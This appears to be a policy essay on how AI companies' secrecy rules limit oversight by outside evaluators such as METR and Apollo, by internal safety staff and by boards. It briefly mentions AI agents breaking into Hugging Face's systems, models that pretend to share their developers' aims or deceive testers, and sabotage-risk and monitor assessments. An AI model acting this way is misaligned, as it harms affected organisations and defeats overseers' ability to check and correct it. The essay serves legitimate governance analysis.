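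The best size also depends on how bad a leak would be compared with missing the problem. If the two are equally bad, the combined expected harm is lowest with about 65 people. If a leak is ten times as bad, the best number falls to about 20, and if missing the problem is ten times as bad, it rises to about 110. Once a leak is more than 25 times as bad, even the first additional reader costs more than the reader's chance of noticing anything is worth. This may be the right way to think about model weights. (Where the company is unsure that a problem exists, it should reduce the harm of missing one accordingly.)

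These results depend heavily on people being independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose everyone in the company relies on the same faulty test, which misses half of all hidden problems, and each person has a 10% chance of reporting any given problem in the other half. Each person's average chance of reporting a problem is still 5%, but the chance that at least one person reports it is about 44% with 20 people and never rises above 50%, however many people the company admits. An outsider who uses a different test may then raise that chance more than 900 additional employees would.

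Selecting people for agreement could have a similar effect. If it cuts each person's chance of reporting from 5% to 1%, a group of 100 has about a 63% chance of producing a report, roughly the same as 20 people in the original example. Each person's chance could also fall in a large group if everyone assumes that someone else has already spoken up. A long access list can therefore provide much less oversight than it appears to.

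Leaks are also correlated, because one break-in to a shared messaging system, like the one at OpenAI in 2023, can expose the whole group's discussions.

The calculation also changes if the company lets people read information without copying it. If this cuts each reader's chance of leaking by nine-tenths, to 0.02% a year, the company could admit 1,000 readers at about the same 18% risk that 100 posed before. Such a reduction is plausible for logs, code and long test reports, which are hard to memorize, but much less plausible for a design idea.

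### The reply from security

Supporters of strict need-to-know object that the example treats a leak and a report too much alike. A foreign intelligence service can study the people on an access list and approach whoever is in debt, resentful or easy to deceive, rather than choosing someone at random, and a longer list gives it more people to study. It needs to succeed with only one of them, whereas a safety warning may need several people to take it seriously before anything changes.

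Some of Kokotajlo's own statements seem to strengthen the objection. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said security experts at major AI companies had told him that China had probably already penetrated the companies and could take whatever it really wanted. He also called Chinese theft of a leading American company's weights "quite plausible". A security team would naturally take this as a reason to give fewer people access.

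Kokotajlo concludes from the same premise that secrecy mostly keeps the public and independent scientists uninformed, while the most capable adversary learns the secret anyway. But even a spy service that could steal anything has to decide which secrets are worth the effort and the risk of exposure, and an additional careless reader reduces both. Controls that would barely slow China may still stop criminals and smaller states. Kokotajlo also takes his premise from experts who were describing what they assumed, not a theft they had observed.

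The security argument for need-to-know rules is strongest for information that would help a thief build or run the model. It is weaker for the fact that a model deceived its testers, or that a company overruled its safety staff, because a rival gains much less from learning either. A company might reasonably leave unfixed weaknesses out of a published safety case, but that doesn't justify hiding them from its board, which has to decide whether the company should keep using the model while it fixes them.

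## The case for controlled access, and what outside evaluators have been shown

By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly endorsed controlled access, the middle course between telling everyone a secret and telling almost nobody. The terms they offered evaluators differed a good deal from each other and from what the companies' leaders had promised.

### The bargain

Anthropic presents controlled access as an exchange. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company gives evaluators deep access to information it cannot publish, and in return they share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks of building its systems. This lets the public learn what outsiders concluded while the information itself stays confidential.

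Anthropic set four conditions for evaluators of the most advanced models. They need enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model only pretended to share its developers' aims. They must be financially and operationally independent of the company. They need access to information about how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work. They must also be able to publish their observations without prior restrictions. An evaluator who lacks any one of these is much less useful. For example, an independent expert with full access who needs permission to publish may end up reporting only the good news.

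Evaluators have argued for deeper access too. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without it, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control. It said this could undermine laws such as the EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53. Apollo has an interest in deeper access because its business is evaluations, but at least one good example shows what access can add.

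In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company concluded that the risk was very low for its model Claude Opus 4 and for a later model, Opus 4.1. Whether the conclusion about Opus 4 extends to Opus 4.1 depends on how much the two models differ, and Anthropic kept some of those details confidential. Readers therefore can't check the comparison themselves, but METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states that its outside evaluators saw the redacted information and, based on it, agreed that the conclusion covered Opus 4.1.

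Supporters of strict need-to-know can object that every evaluator is another place to steal from. METR addresses this risk by applying need-to-know to its own staff. It lets researchers see only the transcripts of models they are authorized to access, restricts logins to most services to approved devices, sorts company data into four categories of sensitivity, and puts information barriers around sensitive material (METR, 2026). These controls make a careless or hacked evaluator less dangerous, but they can't make anyone forget a design idea, which is one reason architecture has been the hardest information for evaluators to get.

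### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

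METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Known member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute in public | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

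SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. It has held early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

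The tiers let Anthropic get to know an evaluator before trusting it with more, which is sensible for security. But a new evaluator can at first publish only what Anthropic approves, and Anthropic decides when the evaluator has earned more freedom, so an evaluator hoping to move up a tier has a reason to be agreeable.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can make METR remove details that fall into one of several narrow categories the two sides defined in advance. For example, if METR concluded that a safeguard was weak partly because of how Anthropic trained the model behind it, Anthropic could have the detail about training removed if it fell into one of those categories, but not the conclusion. METR may then describe the redaction publicly and say whether it thinks Anthropic was justified, provided that it doesn't reveal what the passage said. Readers can't settle such a dispute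 themselves, but they will know that it exists, and a company that redacts to avoid embarrassment risks having its evaluator say so publicly.

An early Reuters story, published by CNA as *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, said the redactions covered areas such as customer data, privileged information and "certain model architecture details". Anthropic would have no architecture details to redact if METR saw none. The category presumably covers details that METR's staff come across in other work, or that Anthropic decides to share with them.

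The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish their assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms largely meet the request for openness. The right to publish without approval should also make prompt publication possible, unless the check for redactions takes too long. The terms nearly meet the request for private interviews, because staff may speak to METR as they would to a colleague. But colleagues often talk with managers present, and an employee who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning needs to be able to do so without the manager finding out.

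By September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions. They asked for broad access, independent control of findings, and protection from retaliation. That protection matters even if a company cannot dismiss an evaluator's staff, because it can decline to invite the evaluator back.

### The dispute over who controls publication

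Anthropic's terms followed a private argument over editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Both had taken a different position in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control" and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

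This account comes from people Reuters did not name, so it deserves some caution. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It confirmed that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

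The replies leave less disagreement about the facts than the story might suggest. Neither company denied wanting some control, and the argument was about how much. The definition of "confidential" may matter more than whether a company has a formal veto. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information in its report without the developer's consent. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential at the time, so a clause like this can restrict publication almost as much as a veto. Anthropic's promise to METR is stronger because it limits redactions to narrow categories agreed beforehand.

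The companies were also considering ways to stop evaluators from carrying secrets to rivals, such as having employees observe embedded teams as they work, or barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An observer would make copying harder, but would also see which questions the evaluators asked and which staff answered them. The bar would harm oversight less, although few people have the right skills and each could work at only one developer at a time.

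### What earlier evaluators could see and say

In the year before October 2026, METR was involved in at least four substantial arrangements for outside access to frontier developers, two of them with Redwood Research. The terms varied widely.

| Arrangement | What evaluators could see | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, October 2025 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, sample test data, answers from staff | A detailed review with comments on Anthropic's redactions, but not its answers to METR's checklist |
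| Frontier Risk Report on four developers, February to March 2026 | The best internal models with their raw reasoning, and private information on how companies used and monitored them | A report that no company had to approve, although each company approved the use of its private information |
| Inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, published August 2026 | Transcripts of the agents' work, during six days at OpenAI | A report that OpenAI commented on and redacted |
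| Pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | A broad summary that OpenAI could redact |

The 2025 review shows how an evaluator can test a company's case without working inside the company. METR first sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a set of questions meant to confirm the assumptions its assessment would depend on most. It then followed up on particular answers in writing and in interviews with key employees. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and to what extent training might have pressured the model to make its written reasoning look acceptable. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work behind it. Asking this on the record is useful because a company hiding a complaint would then have to mislead its evaluator rather than stay silent.

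Anthropic asked METR to publicly assess the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they removed anything material to METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions small and, on balance, justified. They covered details of how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how its models differed between generations, and the status of its internal research. Anthropic also marked each redaction where it occurred, which METR valued because it gave the public some assurance that nothing was missing elsewhere.

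While METR and Anthropic were discussing the review, its list of issues shrank from six significant and 17 minor in an earlier version to three significant and nine minor in the published one. METR says that Anthropic's final report addressed many of its criticisms, which is what a good review should achieve. But an outsider who sees only the final numbers can't tell how many criticisms were dropped because Anthropic fixed the problem and how many because METR changed its mind. Publishing the dropped issues, with the reason for dropping each, would show this.

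Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company before it published one on all four. Unlike some earlier agreements, this one did not require METR to submit its reports for approval, and the companies received a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy.

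METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't rule out that another company joined, disliked what METR was finding and left. The companies could also redact or anonymize their private information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions.

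METR also admitted that its need for good relations with companies had influenced its judgment. It pushed back on redactions only when it thought the matter important enough, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the report is a poor guide to whether Google or Meta was more or less open than the others. METR stood by its conclusions, and its frankness is a reason to trust them, but what it admitted is also a reason to want rules that don't depend on an evaluator's willingness to displease the companies it evaluates.

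### The Hugging Face inquiry

The most open dispute over evaluators' access arose in the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to prevent outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property, OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal in the story that Hindustan Times carried. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI assigned to work with METR and later dismissed, said he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

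OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry. To help interpret the logs, METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, who had publicly called for an investigation. The two organizations planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

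Korbak's worry was justified at first, because two days with incomplete transcripts would have produced a weaker report. But OpenAI responded when the researchers complained, and they praised the access it eventually gave them. The episode also shows why evaluators need a way to check that records are complete. The researchers noticed these gaps, but a company could, intentionally or not, omit records without leaving a visible gap.

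OpenAI redacted non-public information from the published report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Many readers judge an incident's seriousness by a report's tone, so softening the tone can matter even if every fact remains.

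OpenAI's pilot review of its monitoring, which overlapped with this period, gave evaluators much deeper technical access but less freedom to report. They could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, a stricter rule than in some earlier evaluations, and METR and Redwood expected more transparency in future, according to The Straits Times. The rule evidently didn't cover the existence of redactions, since METR said publicly that OpenAI had redacted some findings.

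More access has therefore not always brought more freedom to publish. Companies have an understandable reason for this, since an evaluator who has read the internal code could reveal more than one who has only queried a model. To judge an evaluation, readers need to know how deep the access was, who could remove findings from the public report, and whether the evaluator could object.

### OpenAI's November contracts

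In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company linked these agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that leading AI executives had signed with President Trump in September. The accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't explain how it should work.

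OpenAI said that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). Each assessor gets what its task requires.

Apollo has the most elaborate task, with a team of six spending four months testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged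 that the scope was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some of what it learns.

The rules on talking to staff attracted the most criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", but that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to them at all, and none had access to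 OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

Apollo's right to publish what it hears is also limited. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a test before using a model internally. Apollo can publish this if it can establish it independently, for example from test records. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot publish the engineer's claim.

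This rule has a legitimate purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken and a company has good reason not to want office rumours in an official assessment. But when evaluators ask OpenAI to attest to a claim, it learns what somebody has told them. If only a few approved employees knew about the test, OpenAI could probably guess who it was. Korbak has said that former colleagues have been afraid to talk to third parties since his dismissal, and he wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. A rule that lets evaluators confirm a claim from records, without asking management first, would protect sources better.

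OpenAI can also withhold information for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. It may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a finding to be redacted merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do in the summer pilot.

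In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi praises OpenAI's choice of organizations but concludes that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. He notes that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He quotes Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, who saw evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. Balesni had asked colleagues why evaluators had to negotiate after a public promise of employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

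OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff the company hasn't approved. These are reasonable replies to the complaint that a first attempt is imperfect, but the programme still doesn't match the September promise, because an ordinary employee can talk to most colleagues without permission and can read the company's messages.

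Anthropic has given one organization a broad view, while OpenAI has given four organizations separate tasks. Under OpenAI's approach, there may be no single assessor who sees enough to connect a weakness in training with an unexplained event during internal use. Dividing the work limits what any one assessor can leak, but it creates the same blind spots that compartmentalization creates among staff, unless the assessors can share what they learn.

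### Whether chosen assessors can be independent

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who examines them. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. A company can invite a different evaluator the next year instead of censoring a critical one.

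Money is only part of this problem. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though companies have let it access and use models for free. It also has other funding, and METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR depends entirely on Anthropic for access to the company's internal systems, which no donor can provide.

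The best reply is that METR has criticized Anthropic and kept its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR objected to the small sample and framing of a survey Anthropic had relied on. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. In November, METR published another review of Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research, and NPR reported that the review had caused concern in the field and calls for regulation.

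These cases show that an evaluator chosen by the company can publish unwelcome findings, but not how a company would react to a finding that a model was too dangerous to use, which could harm it far more than an embarrassing review. They also come from the evaluator that Anthropic trusts most, and nobody can observe the criticism that other evaluators decided not to make.

A different kind of conflict arises when a developer might want to buy its assessor. According to a report by The Information that thezvi relays, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal shows some independence, but the prospect of a purchase could still give OpenAI influence over Goodfire. OpenAI's protocols do cover the disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

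Common standards would help, because people would notice if a company offered easier terms to a more compliant evaluator. METR (2025) contributed to one such standard, AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A stronger remedy would be for a regulator or another independent body to choose the evaluator, or at least to have a say before a company replaces one. Companies would then lose some control over who sees their secrets, so evaluators would need stricter vetting than under a voluntary arrangement.

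### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said that evaluators with employee-level access have as much to read as an employee does, and that a small team that also designs its own tests will spend most of its time keeping up. In his experience, two security auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach and leave the rest unexamined. He considered the six-person team a pilot and thought it should grow as models become more capable.

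But evaluators don't have to read everything. As a hypothetical example, suppose six METR staff have time to read a randomly chosen tenth of the relevant documents. If evidence of a problem appears in only one document, they have a 10% chance of reading it. If it appears in 20, their chance of reading at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. So they would probably find a widespread problem but miss an isolated one.

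The calculation fails if the company chooses the sample, because the documents it leaves out may be the ones that matter. It also depends on the evaluators recognizing a problem when they read about it. Talking with staff helps with both difficulties, since an employee who knows where to look can save an evaluator weeks of searching. Letting a team of six evaluators talk freely to everyone who works on the model would probably improve its coverage more than adding a seventh evaluator.

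METR can also concentrate on the claims that a company's safety case depends on most, as it did with its checklist in 2025. If Anthropic argues that a model is safe because a monitor would catch it misbehaving, METR can examine the monitor in detail and spend less time on everything else. This works well for dangers the company has thought of, but it is less likely to find dangers that the company's argument leaves out. Broad access and time to look around are more useful for finding those.

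### Whether the excluded category is the one that matters

An evaluator who sees almost everything may still miss the fact that matters most. For monitorability, that fact could well be the model's architecture, which METR cannot learn from transcripts alone.

The 2025 review gives this objection some support. METR identified only one group of redactions as material to its assessment. They covered the differences between models and an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms) Anthropic had used for Opus 4. Although these details aren't the same as architecture, they show that a safety argument can depend on how a company built a model. In this case, Anthropic let METR see enough to judge whether the argument held.

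Anthropic replies that it can share architectural information when the stakes justify it. But Anthropic decides when they do, and METR can't ask about a design change it doesn't know about. METR's freedom to discuss the limits of its access helps more. If METR couldn't assess whether monitoring would still work on the next model, it could say so publicly, and readers could discount Anthropic's assurances accordingly. This might also pressure Anthropic to let somebody check.

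METR could use its checklist to ask for a written statement on the one design feature that matters here and whether that feature has changed since the last review. A false statement would be a serious matter for whoever signed it, but someone would still have to check whether it was true.

One or two members of the evaluation team could therefore read the design itself, on Anthropic's premises, and tell their colleagues only whether the answer was correct. Two more readers would add little risk of a leak if they were as safe as the employees who already know the design. Anthropic could object that they are less safe, because METR also has an agreement with OpenAI and its staff may one day assess a rival's designs. Anthropic could address much of that concern by barring those two from such work until the design is out of date.

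## What safety staff and boards inside the companies have been shown

A company's own safety staff and directors can miss an important fact, even though they might be expected to see whatever they need without negotiating for access as an outside evaluator must. Somebody may have withheld the fact to protect a secret, or the people who had it may never have passed it on. These failures call for different remedies. A company that withholds a test result for security can admit one more person to the project, but a longer access list doesn't help a director who doesn't know about the test.

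### Information tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025, the Financial Times, citing several people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had begun to divide its staff by project. Under this practice, called information tenting, employees could see or discuss a sensitive project only if the company had admitted them to it. The restrictions kept teams' code, data and even conversations separate, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

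The best-known tent covered o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, developed in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only employees cleared for o1 could discuss it in communal office spaces. OpenAI began tightening its controls in the summer of 2024 and moved faster after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI accused it of building by distillation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to a specific incident.

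One person told the Financial Times that at OpenAI "you either had everything or nothing". This is bad for oversight. Suppose a researcher who studies monitoring wants to know whether a new model will still write out its reasoning. The answer may take one sentence, but if the project's leader can give it to her only by admitting her to the whole project, including the training methods and launch plans, he will probably refuse, and he will be following the rules. A rule that allowed partial access would let him answer her question and keep the rest secret. OpenAI seems to have moved in that direction, since the same person said that more people were later learning what they needed from a project without learning about others.

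The complaints in these accounts are about slow work and poor collaboration. None of the accounts describes a safety researcher who asked to enter a tent and was refused. Safety testers evidently got into the o1 tent before the model's release, because the system card OpenAI published in September 2024 included results from its own safety tests and from Apollo Research. But people who first see a model when it is nearly finished have little chance to influence how the company builds it.

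At least some safety staff learned about designs much earlier. The three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed said they had raised concerns inside the company about potential new architectures that could make models more capable but harder to understand, according to Hindustan Times. Since OpenAI guards its designs closely, this is good evidence that need-to-know rules did not keep these overseers from learning the fact they needed. It is weaker evidence about colleagues whose work was further from the subject.

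OpenAI's need-to-know restrictions also had gaps. Five people told Reuters that the company stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, The Indian Express, November 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights or all the critical details of its models.

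Such a hole can help oversight as well as espionage. A safety researcher could have found a project that nobody had told her about, but only if she knew where to look in a dense and complicated body of code. AI agents have made that search much easier, both for her and for a spy. She might still hesitate, because insider-threat monitoring is meant to catch people opening files unrelated to their work. In August 2026, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. If those engineers close the hole, which they have good reason to do, safety staff will need to be granted access to replace whatever they had through it.

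Even a tester with full access needs time to use it. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's safety staff and outside groups had "just days" to evaluate some of its models. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The later testers needed a later launch date, which looser secrecy rules would not have given them.

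### What the safety frameworks promise

Accounts from unnamed employees are incomplete. The companies' published safety frameworks for catastrophic risks describe what information staff and directors are supposed to receive. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* differ most in what the companies promise ordinary employees.

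| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the evidence | The Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations | Internal experts, who draft a risk report every three to six months |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy |
| What ordinary staff receive | A summary of test results and recommendations, if they ask | A minimally redacted risk report |
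| Who else sees the full report | Not stated | At least 200 employees |
| Where staff report a breach | The company's general policy for raising concerns | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who does not report to that officer |

At OpenAI, an employee has to know enough about a model to ask for the summary, and the company can limit the summary's contents if the information is highly sensitive. Outsiders can't tell how much is left out. OpenAI could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing how many employees ask for summaries and how often it withholds information.

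The Safety Advisory Group sees much more, but the company's leaders appoint its members and chair and can make decisions without its participation, so it has no veto. Its role in day-to-day decisions may also have become less certain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, whereas the 2025 framework has the group review every deployment within its scope. The difference may just be loose wording. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was preparing a new version of the framework, so the 2025 rules may not last.

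A committee also depends on whoever prepares its papers. In its original 2023 framework, OpenAI gave that job to its Preparedness team, which was to send the group regular reports with the latest evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the newspaper is right, it matters who now gathers the evidence and whether they are as free to include bad news.

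OpenAI has a separate framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with Californian and European law. Under its terms, material changes to the framework go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for compliance in the EU. The framework does not specify who inside the company may read an unredacted safety report on a model.

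Anthropic used to share its full risk reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. In July 2026 it reduced this to at least 200 people. It announced the change and explained that some information might be both material to the risk assessment and sensitive enough to need "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grew. This is the clearest public example of a developer withdrawing risk evidence from its safety-minded staff for security reasons.

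The loss may be small, since two hundred readers should be enough to spot a mistake if they don't all think alike. But the policy doesn't specify who chooses them, and a list made up mostly of people who worked on the report would be a poor check on it. Anthropic also expects these readers to object if the public version omits so much that outsiders can't judge the conclusions. Reserving some places for staff from unrelated teams, or letting employees nominate a few readers, would add little security risk.

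Their objections could help trigger an outside review. Anthropic must arrange one if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits something that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report requires a review. But a model counts as highly capable only if it can replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or has helped to accelerate AI progress dramatically, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. Reviewers would see the full report except what Anthropic must remove for legal reasons. They would have to keep details such as model architecture confidential, so Anthropic apparently accepts that an outsider may read them. It has so far kept architecture from METR's embedded staff, however.

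Anthropic's rules for reporting breaches are designed to keep a manager from blocking a complaint. Staff may report anonymously, and if the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company found unsubstantiated, so management can't keep a complaint from the board by rejecting it. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This should help people who know only some of the facts, as many will in a compartmentalized company.

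Anthropic also recommends that once AI can automate research, every developer should have compartments and monitoring strong enough to restrain even its chief executive. This would apply need-to-know rules to the people with the most power to misuse a model, a use of secrecy that its critics rarely oppose.

The other large developers made fewer specific promises to staff in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind's plan for handling a potentially dangerous model would go to internal councils, including one on AGI safety. If a model reached Meta's "high" risk level, the company would have restricted access to a core research team. At "critical", it would have stopped development and given access to only a small number of experts. The fewest people would have had access when evidence of danger was strongest. That makes sense as a defence against theft, but it works for oversight only if some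 of those experts are free to object. xAI assigned risks to named owners and affirmed that employees could take concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. None of the three companies set a minimum number of employees who would see an unredacted report. California law now requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, whatever their frameworks contain.

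### What OpenAI's directors were not told

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

One of them, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that OpenAI had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that directors learned of it on Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked.

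According to *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of Sam Altman by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft ran that board jointly to review new releases. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one of the three.

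Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without that safety board's approval. According to Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors found out only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway on the way out of a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned the test. When Daniel Kokotajlo described the episode to the New York Times in June 2024, Microsoft denied that the test had used GPT-4. A few days later, it acknowledged that Bing had used an early version of the model and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. The missing approval is therefore much better established than anything that rests on a director's memory, but Microsoft's statement doesn't show what OpenAI's executives knew or when.

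Some OpenAI directors also felt that Altman had told them too little about his startup holdings, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Sherry in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. They could no longer work out how he might benefit personally from OpenAI's deals. OpenAI replied that Altman had not led its partnership talks with Reddit, in which he owned a stake, and the Journal reported that he had recused himself from talks with the energy company Helion.

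Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Management may also have stayed silent about ChatGPT because it didn't realize the launch was important, rather than to hide it. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview", based on a type of model that developers could already use, and few people at the company expected it to attract much attention. But if a board hears only about what management considers important, it will miss the same things management does.

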